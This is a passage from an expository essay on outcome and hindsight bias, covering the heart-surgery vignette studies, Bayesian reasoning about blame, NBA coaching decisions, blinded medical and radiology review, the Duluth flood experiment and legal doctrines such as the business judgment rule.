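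Toubia, Gui and colleagues (2025) put the heart case to a much larger sample in *Twin-2K-500*, a survey of 2,058 Americans that covered personality, reasoning and economic choices and included several classic experiments. The average rating of the physician's decision was 1.66 after a success and 0.88 after a death. About four weeks later, the same people answered the same version of the question again, and the averages were 1.64 and 1.04. The second result shows that the gap is stable, but it isn't an independent replication.

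The two versions of this survey question differed in the operation's risk as well as its outcome. Readers of the successful case learned that 8% of patients die from the operation, and readers of the fatal case learned that 2% do. In the survey's published wording for the later round (*Block: Outcome bias – success* and *Block: Outcome bias – failure*), life expectancy is also different, at 70 in the successful case and 75 in the fatal one, but the paper's appendix gives 70 for both. By the same arithmetic as before, the successful operation offered 13.8 more years on average and the fatal one offered either 14.7 or 19.6, so the physician whose patient died had made the better choice on either wording.

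Write *R* for the average rating and *B* for the outcome bias at a fixed 8% risk. Leaving aside the uncertainty about life expectancy, the gap that the survey measured is

$$\bar R(8\%,\text{success})-\bar R(2\%,\text{death})=B-\left[\bar R(2\%,\text{death})-\bar R(8\%,\text{death})\right].$$

The term in brackets is the credit that raters give for a safer operation. If they give any, the measured gap of 0.78 is smaller than the true bias. Toubia and colleagues mention that the risk was greater in the successful version, but they don't correct for it, and couldn't have with these data, because no group read about a successful operation with a 2% risk or a fatal one with an 8% risk. This difference in risk strengthens the evidence that the bias exists but makes its size less certain. It also means that 0.78 and the 1.36 from Aiyer and colleagues measure different things.

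The survey was meant for building "digital twins", language models that answer as a particular person would. Toubia and colleagues gave GPT-4.1-mini, now an old model, each participant's other answers and had it rate the operation in that person's place. The simulated raters all approved of the decision, with no significant difference between the two versions. A careful judge would have rated the fatal operation higher because it had better odds. Toubia and colleagues suggest that the model may trust doctors more than people do. Only 4% of the simulated participants refused a vaccine that carried a risk of death but halved the overall danger, compared with 45% of the real ones.

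### When a death is fair evidence

Outside an experiment a bad result often does reveal something about the person who made the decision. Suppose that half the physicians in a city are good and lose 2% of their patients, while the other half are poor and lose 8%. You know nothing else about a certain physician, and one of her patients dies. By Bayes' rule,

$$P(\text{good}\mid\text{death})=\frac{0.5\times0.02}{0.5\times0.02+0.5\times0.08}=0.20.$$

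If the patient survives instead,

$$P(\text{good}\mid\text{survival})=\frac{0.5\times0.98}{0.5\times0.98+0.5\times0.92}\approx0.52.$$

A death should lower your confidence that the physician is good from 50% to 20%, but a survival should raise it by less than two percentage points, because most patients survive with either kind of physician. Each death divides the odds that she is good by four, while each survival multiplies them by only 1.065, so it takes about 22 survivals to offset one death. It can therefore be reasonable to blame people for disasters more than we praise them for ordinary success. Baron and Hershey make a similar point about space-shuttle accidents, where people who know only the outcome can reasonably guess at first that the decision was bad.

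Now give the judge the file. Let *h* again be the information set, *a* the action and *o* the outcome. The odds that the physician is good become

$$\frac{P(\text{good}\mid h,a,o)}{P(\text{poor}\mid h,a,o)}=\frac{P(\text{good}\mid h,a)}{P(\text{poor}\mid h,a)}\times\frac{P(o\mid h,a,\text{good})}{P(o\mid h,a,\text{poor})}.$$

The outcome is evidence only if the last fraction differs from 1. For a death in the city it was 2/8, because patients of poor physicians ran greater risks for reasons the judge could not see, such as a missed warning sign or an operation on someone too frail for it. In the heart case the judge knows the man's condition, the choice and the 8% risk, and in the fourth experiment also knows that someone else performs the surgery. The man's risk of dying is 8% whether a good or a poor adviser sends him to that operation, so the fraction is 8/8, or 1, and the death does not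 change the odds.

The choice itself can still count against the physician. If 8% was too high a risk for so little benefit, recommending the operation was a sign of poor judgment, and equally so whether the operation succeeded or failed.

A judge can therefore ask whether, given everything in the file, a bad decision-maker was more likely than a good one to get this result. Most real files fall between the two extremes. Suppose the notes account for most of the difference between physicians, so that among patients who look like this one on paper, 4% die under good physicians and 5% under poor ones. A death should then lower the chance that the physician is good from 50% to 44%. A reviewer who lowers it to 20% has used the figure that applies when there is no file.

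Raters in an experiment may also doubt the information in the file. Someone who suspects that this particular man's risk was higher than 8%, and that the physician should have known it, will treat his death as confirmation. Baron and Hershey accept that this may happen, and they count it as a bias unless the judge has a good reason for the doubt. Such doubt is hard to rule out in medicine, where cases are seldom as simple as a one-paragraph description. It is much less plausible for a fair roulette wheel, yet the result affected ratings more in the roulette case than in the operations.

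Results can also properly be used to improve the next decision. The student can learn something about the second card in the mystery deck from the first, although she can't use it to judge whether she was right to choose that deck. If she draws a card from the ordinary deck and puts it back, it doesn't help her predict the next card or judge her choice of deck.

### Blame and responsibility

Grading someone's thinking is different from deciding how much to blame them. Baron and Hershey discuss a 1966 experiment by Walster, in which people held a driver more responsible for an accident when the damage was worse. They don't count this as outcome bias, because the word "responsible" may have led people to think about punishment. It can make sense to punish more heavily for greater harm, since we rarely know what the driver knew and serious damage is some sign of carelessness. Legal negligence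 depends on whether someone took reasonable care, and a court usually decides this after the harm has happened.

A worse outcome could increase blame by making the harm seem to have been more likely. Mitchell and Kalb tested this in 1981 with nurses who read about a colleague's lapse, such as leaving a bed rail down. Nurses who read that the patient fell out of bed thought a fall had been more probable and held the colleague more responsible. But among nurses who read the same ending, those who thought the fall more probable did not hold her significantly more responsible, so the probability estimate did not seem to explain the blame. Baron and Hershey add that the higher estimate may not have been an error, because a fall is some evidence that the patient was restless and that the nurse on duty could have seen it.

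The online raters in the heart case assigned more responsibility after a success than after a failure, 6.01 against 5.51 out of 7. This reverses Walster's result, perhaps because people can be responsible for good outcomes as well as bad ones. A judge who wants to know whether a decision was sound should ask about that directly. Aiyer and colleagues also found that people who read about a success were more inclined to think most others would have chosen the operation. In an exploratory analysis, this belief accounted for about 15% of the outcome bias.

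There is less evidence about how to reduce the bias. Aiyer and colleagues cite 2016 work by Sezer and others, in which people relied less on the outcome after their attention was drawn to the decision-maker's intentions. Baron and Hershey recommend working through a bad decision again from the position of the person who made it, but they did not test this. Their first experiment suggests another method: having the judge grade a second copy of the file with the opposite ending. The two grades should match, and any difference would show the judge how much the result had affected them. This would not remove the bias completely, since the students who saw both endings still favoured the success in 44% of pairs.

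### Basketball coaches after a one-point loss

Unlike the raters in these studies, professional coaches have something at stake, and they review their own decisions after every game. *Sticking with What (Barely) Worked* (Lefgren, Platt and Price, 2015) examined how coaches in the National Basketball Association (NBA) changed their strategy after wins and losses. The starting line-up is the natural measure, since a player who loses his place after a defeat bears some of the consequences.

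Unlike someone judging the heart case, a coach doesn't know exactly how good his line-up is, so the score is fair evidence, and a 20-point defeat should worry him more than a 5-point one. But a one-point loss is almost the same evidence as a one-point win. In Behavioral Scientist's *The Blame Game*, one of the economists explains that teams that narrowly won and teams that narrowly lost had almost identical records over the five games before and the five games after. Yet in data from more than 20,000 games, coaches were 17% more likely to change their starters after a close loss than after a close win.

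The researchers also looked at opponents' free throws, the unopposed shots awarded after a foul. A coach can limit how many his team gives away but has little influence over how many go in. In February 2010, the Detroit Pistons lost by six points to the Los Angeles Clippers, who made 22 of their 24 free throws while Detroit made 10 of 22. This kind of luck strongly affected final scores but had almost no relation to the margins that betting markets predicted, so it seems nobody could foresee it. When opponents made 80% of their free throws instead of 70%, coaches were about half a percentage point more likely to change their starters for the next game.

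That effect is small, but it is clearer evidence because a coach has no reason to judge his own players by the other team's accuracy. The jump between narrow wins and narrow losses might instead reflect outcome bias in owners or fans, since a coach who knows that the line-up is sound may change it to satisfy them. Either way, the changes seem to do harm. The researchers estimated that hasty adjustments led to about one extra loss per team each season, according to *moral victories might spare you losing again* from BYU News, which is published by the economists' university.

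Lefgren and colleagues had reported the same pattern among professional football coaches in a 2011 version of their paper. *Replication: Do coaches stick with what barely worked?* (2023) confirmed the NBA result and found similar behaviour in women's professional basketball, college basketball and the National Football League, although the effect had weakened over time in some cases.

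## Doctors reviewing other doctors: severity of harm and blinded review

A doctor who reviews a colleague's case usually has less at stake than a coach, who reviews his or her own choices, often under pressure from owners and fans. The doctor also knows far more about medicine than the students who rated the heart operation in Baron and Hershey's study. Hospitals and courts rely on such reviewers partly because they expect experts to be less likely to judge a decision by its outcome.

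### The same anesthetic with a worse injury

Caplan, Posner and Cheney (1991), in *Effect of outcome on physician judgments of appropriateness of care*, asked 112 practicing anesthesiologists to judge the care in 21 cases in which a patient was injured under anesthesia. Some of the injuries were temporary and others permanent. For each case, the researchers wrote a second version that changed only the injury, from temporary to permanent or the reverse. They randomly divided the original and altered cases into two sets and gave each set to different reviewers, who did not know the purpose of the study. Each reviewer applied a personal standard of what a sensible, careful anesthesiologist would do, and could call the care appropriate, call it less than appropriate, or decline to judge it.

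The share of "appropriate" ratings fell by 31 percentage points when a temporary injury was changed to a permanent one, and rose by 28 points when a permanent injury was changed to a temporary one. Severity had a statistically significant effect in 15 of the 21 pairs. It may also have affected reviewers' ratings in the other six, because if half of the reviewers saw each version, a shift of less than about 18 points would usually have missed significance.

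All the patients in these cases suffered some injury, so more severe harm was enough to produce the effect, even without a contrast between success and failure.

An anesthesiologist reviewing a real case could reasonably treat the severity of the injury as evidence about the care. Damage from a lack of oxygen depends partly on how long the lack lasted, so if the file is vague about timing, a permanent injury suggests that someone reacted slowly. In the experiment, the researchers had invented half of the injuries without telling the reviewers. As with Fischhoff's invented endings, this shows that severity caused the shift in judgments, but not how much of a shift would be reasonable in a real case.

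### Case notes from the emergency department

Many hospitals check their standards by having clinicians read old case notes and score the care. *Hindsight bias critically impacts on clinicians' assessment of care quality* (Banham-Hall and Stevens, 2019) reports an online survey of 93 clinicians that imitated this process. Each clinician read three cases for a fictional review meeting and scored the care given before discharge from 1 (very poor) to 5 (excellent). For each case, each clinician was randomly assigned to read that the patient had recovered fully or had died shortly after going home.

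PhyschedUp's *Read the Following Case* (2021), a teaching page, reprints the notes of one of these patients. Mrs. J, aged 75, came in with a painful, swollen knee and no history of injury. She could walk with a limp, rated her pain 10 out of 10 and had a temperature of 37.6°C. A nurse practitioner diagnosed soft tissue inflammation and sent her home with painkillers less than two and a half hours after a nurse first saw her. Clinicians who read that she recovered gave this care a median score of 4 ("good"), while those who read that she died gave it a median of 2 ("poor").

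One entry in the notes records pain in the right knee, although the examination and diagnosis concern the left. A reader who knows that Mrs. J recovered may take this for a clerical error, while one who knows that she died may see carelessness. Knowing the outcome could make the entry seem more important, as it did with the British officers' caution in the Gurkha passage.

In one study, clinicians scored the care in a headache case as adequate when the patient recovered and poor when the patient died. The outcome made no significant difference in a chest pain case. Senior clinicians were as susceptible as junior ones. *Hindsight bias in Emergency Medicine*, a commentary published on the emergency-medicine blog St Emlyn's, points out that the study was small, probably drew its volunteers from one institution and didn't vary the order of the cases. It also notes that every case received the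 full range of scores, from very poor to excellent. When a hospital relies on a single reviewer, the score may therefore reflect that person's general strictness as well as outcome bias.

Banham-Hall and Stevens expect biased reviews to cause harm whether the patient dies or survives. British health services have a legal duty of candour, which requires them to be open with families when care goes wrong. After a death, biased reviewers could lead them to tell the family that an error caused it when it did not. When a patient survives, reviewers may overlook errors that the hospital could have learned from.

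A larger study can separate blame for bad outcomes from credit for good ones. Plaum, Visser and colleagues (2024), in *Using case vignettes to study the presence of outcome, hindsight, and implicit*, bias, surveyed 191 Dutch doctors, mostly emergency physicians, and told some of them nothing about how each case ended. The four cases came from an earlier American study by Gupta and others and ranged from excellent care to poor care. These are the percentages of doctors who called the care adequate in three of them:

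| Case and intended quality of care | Good outcome | No outcome given | Bad outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abdominal pain, good care | 88 | 84 | 44 |
| Trauma, below-average care | 43 | 31 | 9 |
| Chest pain, poor care | 24 | 8 | 5 |

For abdominal pain, nearly all of the gap came from blame. A bad outcome lowered the care's rating by 40 points, while a good one raised it by only four. For chest pain, most of the gap came from undeserved credit. Few doctors approved of that care to begin with, so a bad outcome could hardly lower its rating, but a good one tripled the share who found it adequate. Each group had only about 60 doctors, so these figures are rough.

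In the fourth case, a headache with excellent care, the outcome made no significant difference. Plaum and colleagues suggest this was because the bad outcome was so rare that all the doctors recognized it as rare. Reviewers may also find less to criticize when care is good.

The study found hindsight bias as well as outcome bias. Doctors who didn't know how the abdominal case ended put the chance of a bad outcome at 14.9%, compared with 32.4% among those who had read that the outcome was bad. Some of the harsher grades may therefore reflect a higher estimate of the risk.

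About two-thirds of the Dutch doctors had at least ten years of clinical experience, and experience had no detectable effect on their ratings. However, Aiyer and colleagues mention a suggestion that seniority weakens outcome bias, and Plaum and colleagues cite a 1991 study in which trainees showed more of a related bias than experienced physicians. Clinical experience also differs from experience of judging colleagues, and only one of the 191 Dutch doctors had served on a medical disciplinary committee.

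### Supervisors who explain their grades

People who supervise trainees have practice in grading and in explaining their grades. In *Does Knowledge of Clinical Case Outcome Influence Supervisor Evaluation of Resident Clinical Reasoning?*, van Sassen, Mamede and colleagues (2025) tested 62 supervisors of trainee general practitioners in Rotterdam. They had worked as medical specialists for 19.5 years on average and as supervisors for almost eight.

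Each supervisor read six cases in which the trainee settled on one diagnosis and failed to consider another plausible one. For example, the trainee treats a breathless patient for pneumonia without considering a clot in the lung. In one version of this case the patient recovers on antibiotics, and in the other the patient gets worse because there was a clot. The oversight is the same in both. Each supervisor saw three cases that ended well and three that ended badly.

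Dutch schools and universities mark from 1 to 10, and 6 is a pass. The average mark was 6.26 when the patient recovered and 5.25 when the patient came to harm, so the worse outcome lowered the average from a pass to a fail.

The supervisors also wrote comments on each trainee. About 97% of their points concerned the diagnostic process or at least did not mention the result, so a reader would find little sign that the result had influenced the mark. However, they made more criticisms when the patient had come to harm (2.35 per case, against 1.80 otherwise). The supervisors then marked each trainee again, and the marks did not change significantly. Writing out reasons is evidently not enough to remove outcome bias, although the researchers did not ask anyone to argue for the opposite ending, a remedy with better support.

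### How to blind a radiologist

Radiology is unusually well suited to blinded review because the main evidence is an image. A second radiologist can look at the same image the first one saw, unchanged by what later happened to the patient.

Radiologists also especially need blinding. Someone who knows where a tumour later appeared may find it easily on an old scan that looked normal at the time. Robinson and Mehta (2021), in *Bias in Radiology Litigation*, call this visual hindsight bias and compare it to finding Waldo in a crowded picture, which is faster for a reader who has found him before. Maryellen Giger, editor of the *Journal of Medical Imaging*, says in Health Imaging's *'Visual hindsight bias'* that the bias helps explain why radiologists see "missed" lesions on earlier mammograms once they know the diagnosis.

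To blind a review, someone other than the reviewer removes the patient's name, the original report and any mention of the outcome or the lawsuit, then places the disputed scan among similar, ordinary ones. Several radiologists from outside the case read the whole set and report what they see, as they would at work. The person who prepared the set then counts how many missed the disputed finding. The original reader's miss was an ordinary one if most of them also missed the finding, but it needs explaining if nearly all of them found it.

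Semelka, Ryan and colleagues (2010), in *Objective Determination of Standard of Care*, did this with a CT scan from a settled malpractice suit, taken after the patient suffered major trauma. Four radiologists testifying for the plaintiff had identified three findings missing from the original report: fractures in the third and tenth thoracic vertebrae, and a one-millimetre widening of the small joints at the tenth. The lawsuit was based on the widening, according to AuntMinnie's *AJR study finds holes in malpractice expert witness testimony* (2010).

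The researchers sent 31 radiologists this scan mixed in with five others, chosen to resemble an ordinary emergency caseload. They told them the study was about the performance of individual radiologists. None reported the widening or the upper fracture, and 19 reported the lower fracture.

If even one comparable radiologist in ten would have reported the widening, the chance that all 31 would miss it, as they did, is 0.9<sup>31</sup>, or about 4%. The original reader could hardly be at fault for omitting it. The original reader also missed the lower fracture, as did 12 of the 31 (39%), but the other 19 found it. Someone still has to set a standard for whether a miss that common is acceptable, because counting readers can't settle it.

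The counts also don't show that hindsight misled the four experts, because the experts differed from the blinded readers in more than knowing the outcome. They also worked for one side, and the plaintiff's lawyers may have chosen them for their opinions. Leonard Berlin, a radiologist who speaks on malpractice, told AuntMinnie that such a large discrepancy didn't seem logical. He also called the proposal to replace paid experts with blinded panels "impractical and naive", since a jury hears one expert from each side.

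Robinson and Mehta describe three ways of blinding a single expert. In the *sub-rosa* method, the intermediary puts the disputed scan into the expert's daily work as if it belonged to a current patient. This blinds the expert most completely but is the hardest to arrange, because hospitals generally forbid false patient records on their systems and somebody must pose as the referring doctor in case the expert telephones. In a *second read*, the expert interprets a small set of scans, knowing that at least one is the subject of a lawsuit but not which. In the *oversight* method, the expert also receives the original reports and says whether each met the standard of care.

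In the oversight method, the expert answers the question that a court wants answered, but reads each scan already knowing someone else's conclusions. In a second read, the expert doesn't see those conclusions, and others compare the readings. Robinson and Mehta say that lawyers have used these two methods in more than 130 lawsuits and found them reliable. Because they founded and run a company that sells the service, this is a supplier's account of its customers' satisfaction.

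### Grading before learning the outcome

Blinding can also be temporary. An analyst who has seen a suspect's DNA profile may read a faint or ambiguous trace from the crime scene as a match, so forensic scientists developed *sequential unmasking*. The analyst examines the trace and records her findings and her confidence in them before she sees the suspect's profile. Under the version that Itiel Dror and colleagues published in 2015, she may then revise her findings within limits, but the original findings stay on file and she must document each change.

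A medical reviewer could work the same way. For Mrs. J, the reviewer would read the notes up to her discharge, score the care and give reasons. The reviewer would then learn that she died, and could change the score only by adding a dated explanation. That explanation would need to give a reason beyond her death that a colleague could check, such as "The post-mortem found an infection, and on rereading the notes I think the temperature should have prompted a test."

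Complete blinding would prevent reviewers from learning anything from the outcome, including what Hedden thinks they can fairly learn from it. Sequential unmasking lets reviewers revise their scores after learning the outcome and records how much the scores change. But the record can't show whether a change was justified. The Rotterdam supervisors readily gave process-based reasons for marks that the ending had affected, and a reviewer could do the same for a revised score. The first score is therefore the more trustworthy guide to whether the decision was reasonable, unless the reviewer's explanation identifies something they had really overlooked.

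Lawyers and doctors have recommended simpler versions of blinded review. Canadian Lawyer's *When radiologists get it wrong* advises plaintiffs' lawyers to have their expert read the images before learning the outcome, partly because such an opinion stands up better to cross-examination. Arnold (2002), in *Hindsight bias in medicolegal expert reports*, a letter about cases against general practitioners, recommends asking for the doctor's complete notes on the patient. The expert should read them from the first visit onwards, before reading the allegations or what happened after the incident. This requires almost nothing extra, but an expert whom a lawyer has approached already suspects that something went wrong.

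### Experts who do not know who hired them

"Blind" has another meaning in research on expert witnesses. In the scheme that the legal scholar Christopher Robertson proposed in 2010, an intermediary chooses and pays the expert, who doesn't know which side asked for the opinion. This protects against loyalty to a client, but the expert may still know that the patient died unless the intermediary also withholds the outcome.

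In a 2012 experiment reported in *The Effect of Blinded Experts on Juror Verdicts*, Robertson and Yokum tested how jurors respond to blinded experts. They showed 275 mock jurors a video of a staged malpractice trial with two medical experts, and randomly varied whether one of them, or neither, was blinded. According to Expert Institute, a company that supplies expert witnesses, using a blinded expert doubled a side's chance of a favourable verdict.

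That result gives lawyers a reason to use blinded experts, but it concerns how persuasive the experts were. The experiment randomly assigned what jurors heard about each expert instead of basing it on a real blinded review, so it can't show whether blinded opinions are more accurate. Semelka's comparison bears more directly on accuracy, although it covers only one disputed scan.

### Selection, late entries and questions that need the outcome

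Removing the outcome from a file doesn't help much if the reviewer can guess it from having been sent the file. As Robinson and Mehta put it, lawyers don't send experts the records of unremarkable patients. Suppose that 2% of a hospital's patients come to harm, and that the hospital reviews all of their files but only 1% of the others. Then

$$P(\text{harm}\mid\text{review})=\frac{0.02}{0.02+0.98\times0.01}\approx 67\%.$$

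A reviewer who knows how the hospital chooses files should therefore think harm more likely than not before opening one. If the hospital mixed in nine files of unharmed patients for each file of a harmed patient, the probability of harm would fall to 10%.

Editing the notes cannot hide the outcome from reviewers when a review covers only patients who died. In the British part of *Reviewing deaths in British and US hospitals*, for example, 22 trained clinicians examined the notes of 191 patients, all of whom had died.

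Choosing files at random removes the clue. *Image Interpretation Discrepancy Rates Measured by External Peer Review* (Merritt and Baram-Clothier, 2013) describes a program in which experienced academic radiologists checked more than 12,600 readings by 42 radiologists, with 200 to 300 random cases for each. The American Medical Foundation, the organization behind the program, gives an error rate of 3 to 4% in *Radiology Peer Review* and says this is ten times the rate reported through Radpeer, the American College of Radiology's review process. Outside reviewers may be stricter than colleagues, and the foundation has an interest in the comparison. Random review also takes a lot of work, since at that rate about 96 of every 100 readings would contain no error. But it can find poor care that happened to end well, which is why Plaum and colleagues also favour reviewing cases whatever their outcome.

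Written records are harder to blind than scans. A doctor may write up a morning's consultation in the afternoon, after the patient has collapsed, and include a warning that had seemed too minor to mention. Someone may also correct or add to an entry weeks later, after a complaint. An intermediary who deletes everything dated after the consultation will miss both, because these entries describe the consultation. The intermediary has to go by when each entry was typed, and even then must look for hints in what remains. Robinson and Mehta consider blinding impractical for most medical records.

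*The challenges in defining and measuring diagnostic error* points out that reviewers can establish whether a diagnosis was wrong only in retrospect, when they have more information about the correct one. A commentary on PSNet, the patient-safety site of a US government agency, says that reviewers who classify diagnostic mistakes should not learn the outcome. The two positions are compatible if one reviewer uses the later tests or the post-mortem to decide whether the diagnosis was correct, and another uses only the notes as they stood at the time to decide whether it was reasonable. Turtel and colleagues divided the work similarly when they had one model establish the result of an event without seeing the forecast.

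## Courts: the flood experiment and legal rules against hindsight

Courts can seldom divide the work between two reviewers. The same jury usually hears how someone was hurt and then decides whether the defendant had been careful enough beforehand. In a negligence case, the law asks what the defendant knew or should have known before the harm. Learned Hand, an American court judge, gave the test a compact form in 1947. If *B* is the burden of a precaution, *P* the probability of an injury without it and *L* the size of the loss, leaving the precaution out is negligent when

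$$B < P\times L.$$

All three quantities describe the situation before the accident. News of an accident is most likely to distort the estimate of *P*.

### A drawbridge in Duluth

In *Ex Post ≠ Ex Ante*, Kamin and Rachlinski (1995) built a case in which students had to judge only *P*, the yearly chance of a flood. Each of 76 Stanford students listened to a half-hour recording, with slides, about a new drawbridge in Duluth. The bridge was unattended in winter, when the river usually froze and no boats passed. Ice or debris could still lodge under it and dam the river, and an operator could prevent a flood by raising the bridge. An operator would cost $100,000 a year and a flood would do $1 million of damage, so the city should hire an operator if the yearly chance of a flood was above 10%.

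Twenty-five of the students heard a recording of a planning hearing, held before the city had made its decision. The others heard a civil trial, held after the city had decided against an operator. In the bridge's first winter, a barge had broken loose during a thaw, jammed under the bridge with the ice and caused a flood, and the owner of a flooded bakery had sued. The same actors gave nearly the same testimony in both recordings. In the trial recording, the judge told the students to use only what the city could have known when it made its decision.

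The testimony supported very different estimates of the flood risk. The river had reached dangerous levels in five of the past 60 years, though never as high as the new bridge. One dock inspector had seen no boat break loose in ten winters, while a retired inspector claimed that four or five had in 40 years but couldn't recall the occasions. A student who took the retired inspector's rate as the flood risk would estimate 10 to 12.5% a year. A student who thought a flood required both high water and a loose boat, and treated the two as independent, would estimate about 1%.

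Before the flood, 6 of 25 students (24%) wanted the operator. After it, 15 of 26 (58%) held the city liable for not hiring one. Another 25 students heard the trial with an instruction meant to counter hindsight, and 14 (56%) held the city liable.

In that version, the court judge warned that "hindsight vision is always 20/20" and asked the students to think of all the ways the event might have gone differently or not happened. The defence lawyer invited them to picture an operator in a booth all winter, watching for floods. This was a weak form of consider-the-opposite, because the students didn't have to write down an alternative or give a reason for it. Kamin and Rachlinski suspect this is why the instruction failed. With groups this small, the experiment could have missed a modest benefit, but it would probably have detected one that removed most of the gap.

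The students also estimated the yearly chance of a flood. Their answers average about 9% before the flood and 13% after it. This four-point shift more than doubled the share who found against the city, because the evidence put the risk close to the 10% threshold. Disputes that reach a verdict are often close, so a small error in estimating probability can change the outcome.

A four-point shift may even be reasonable. By the formula given earlier for Hedden's argument, a rise from 9% to 13% is justified if a reader's uncertainty about what the evidence supports has a standard deviation of about six points. Testimony that can be read as supporting a probability of 1% or 12% might well leave someone that unsure.

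However, the students' estimates may not have determined their decisions. Before the flood, students who wanted the operator gave an average estimate of 15.9%, compared with 7.0% for those who did not. After the flood, the average was 17.8% for students who blamed the city and 6.5% for those who did not. Fourteen students wrote 5% and eleven wrote 15%. Some may have first decided whether the city should pay, then chosen a number on the side of the threshold that matched their decision. That would be closer to outcome bias, which *Hindsight Bias and Tort Liability* names alongside hindsight bias as a distortion in negligence cases.

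A trial also differs from a hearing in that it invites people to assign blame. The students got no instruction that the plaintiff has to prove his case, which should protect some defendants in a real court, and they decided alone, without a jury's discussion. The group that judged beforehand may also have been wrong. Kamin and Rachlinski allow that people may underestimate dangers that have not yet materialized, but they point out that defendants are supposed to be judged under the law by what seemed reasonable at the time.

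They expect harsh verdicts to make people spend too much on safety. The flood case wouldn't have this effect. At a 9% risk, a city that had to pay for every flood would lose 90,000 dollars a year on average, which is less than the operator's wages. Overspending becomes likely when a precaution removes only part of a danger but frees its buyer from all liability. Suppose an operator would cut the yearly risk from 12% to 5%. That would prevent an average of 70,000 dollars of damage a year, but the wages would be 100,000. If courts always blamed a city without an operator and never blamed one with an operator, the city would hire one to save 120,000 dollars a year in expected damages, and the public would lose a net 30,000 dollars a year.

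### Court judges on appeals and searches

Most of what is known about hindsight bias in professional court judges comes from Guthrie, Rachlinski and Wistrich, two legal scholars and a serving federal magistrate judge, who tested large groups of judges with hypothetical cases. For *Inside the Judicial Mind* (2001), they gave federal magistrate judges a summary of a prisoner's lawsuit against state officials, told different judges that the appeal had ended in different ways, and asked each which ending had been most likely. The patent scholar Mandel calculates in *A Nonobvious Comparison* that knowing the ending shifted the answers of 24% of the judges. The corresponding figures in three studies of mock jurors, including the flood experiment, ranged from 24% to 34%. Aileen Oeberst and Ingke Goeckenjan also found hindsight bias when they tested court judges on negligence in 2016, according to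 Palo Alto University's *Negligence Judgments by Judges Biased by Hindsight*.

Research on police searches gave a different result. In the United States, the police generally need *probable cause*, meaning good reason to expect that a search will turn up evidence of a crime. A court judge may decide whether probable cause exists before the search, when an officer asks for a warrant, or afterwards, when the police have searched without a warrant and the accused asks the court to exclude what they found. The standard is the same, but in the second situation the court judge knows how the search ended.

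Rachlinski, Guthrie and Wistrich (2011), in *Probable Cause, Probability, and Hindsight*, ran three experiments on hindsight in probable-cause rulings with 900 state and federal court judges. Knowing that a search had found incriminating evidence shifted judges' estimates of how likely it had been to find something, but they ruled much as judges deciding before the search did.

Knowing the outcome sways laypeople more on such questions. Kamin and Rachlinski describe two earlier experiments, by Casper and others in 1989 and Kagehiro and others in 1991, in which the result of a search affected mock jurors' or students' judgments about whether it had been lawful. Being asked about a search doesn't by itself protect people from hindsight bias, so training or experience probably helps.

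Precedent is one likely reason. American courts have ruled on thousands of searches, so a court judge can compare the facts with earlier decisions about an informer's tip or a smell of drugs without working out a probability. Judges have less precedent to use in negligence cases like the flood experiment, since few earlier cases involve a drawbridge in a thaw. The form of the question may also matter, because the question in the prisoner's case was which result had been most likely, which invites hindsight directly, while a ruling on probable cause is a yes-or-no decision about a legal category.

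Routine may also help court judges resist hindsight bias. The accused asks a court to exclude evidence only after a search has found some, so nearly every search that judges review this way was successful. A judge who let success count in favour of a search would hardly ever exclude evidence. No experiment has varied precedent, the form of the question and routine separately, so their relative importance is unknown.

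*Judging the Judiciary by the Numbers* (Rachlinski and Wistrich, 2017), a review of research on court judges, concludes that judges are on the whole excellent decision-makers who sometimes resist errors that ordinary adults make. It adds that researchers tend to look for failings, and that no study gives a usable estimate of how many real cases such errors affect. The search experiments show that a judge can misjudge the odds and still rule soundly, as long as the ruling doesn't depend on them.

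### Rules that keep the outcome out of the question

Several legal doctrines reduce the effect of hindsight bias, whatever their original purpose. Rachlinski (2012), in *A Positive Psychological Theory of Judging in Hindsight*, explains them as ways courts have adapted to a bias that jurors can't suppress at will.

*Graham v. Connor* (1989) set a legal rule about which information counts when courts judge police force. Dethorne Graham, a diabetic who felt an insulin reaction coming on, hurried into a shop for orange juice, saw a long queue and hurried out again. Officer Connor found this suspicious and stopped the car Graham had left in. Other officers handcuffed Graham and injured him before Connor learned that nothing had happened in the shop. The US Supreme Court held that courts must judge such force "from the perspective of a reasonable officer on the scene". Under that standard, courts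 consider his friend's explanation that Graham was having a "sugar reaction", which the officers heard at the time, but don't hold his innocence against the officers, because they learned of it later.

Like the instruction that failed in the flood trial, the standard specifies what jurors must disregard but doesn't help them disregard it. It also makes the officer an important witness, since he can best describe what he saw and feared. Some courts considered only the seconds before a shot and ignored the officer's earlier mistakes, a practice the Supreme Court rejected in *Barnes v. Felix* (2025). Even when courts apply the standard well, people whom the police hurt by an honest mistake may receive no compensation.

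In company law, courts go further and largely stop judging whether a decision was good. Under the *business judgment rule*, an American court presumes that directors were informed, acted in good faith and honestly believed they were serving the company's interest. Shareholders who sue over a failed investment must first show a flaw in how the directors reached the decision, for instance that a director stood to gain personally or that the board didn't inform itself. If they can't, the court normally won't weigh the merits of the investment. Under a rule like this, the Duluth jury would decide whether the committee had heard the engineer and compared the costs, and wouldn't need to estimate *P*.

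A court that reviews the process can also fault directors for a decision that turned out well. In *Smith v. Van Gorkom* (1985), Trans Union's directors had agreed to sell the company for well above its market price. Delaware's highest court found them grossly negligent because they approved the sale after a two-hour meeting, without a study of what the company was worth. But a board that commissions thorough reports and then makes a foolish decision usually avoids liability. Directors therefore have an incentive to collect paperwork, and shareholders bear the losses from some bad decisions that no court will punish.

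Courts can also avoid estimating *P* in hindsight by using a standard set before the accident. American courts accept an industry's customs and safety regulations as evidence of reasonable care, and Mandel gives this as one reason negligence is a more definite standard than the test for whether an invention was too obvious to patent. A flood would not change a written rule on when a drawbridge needs a winter operator. Medical malpractice cases rely heavily on customary practice, but the experts who describe the custom usually know how the patient fared. Semelka's study of blinded radiologists suggests how much such testimony can differ from what colleagues actually do.

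Relying on custom is risky because a whole trade may be careless. In *The T. J. Hooper* (1932), two tugs had lost their barges in a storm off New Jersey, and neither had a working radio to receive the weather forecast. Few tug owners supplied radios at the time, but Judge Learned Hand held that an entire industry can lag behind what prudence requires. A court that follows him can hold a defendant liable for following a negligent custom. But the court must then decide for itself what prudence required, already knowing the outcome, so custom no longer protects its judgment from hindsight.

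Courts can also withhold part of the outcome from jurors. In a *split trial*, the jury first decides whether the defendant is liable and hears about the extent of the harm only if it finds him liable. Kamin and Rachlinski cite two studies in which splitting trials may have made juries less likely to find defendants liable. Fewer verdicts for plaintiffs don't prove that the verdicts were more accurate, but severity alone changed the anesthesiologists' ratings in Caplan's experiment, so split trials address a demonstrated problem.

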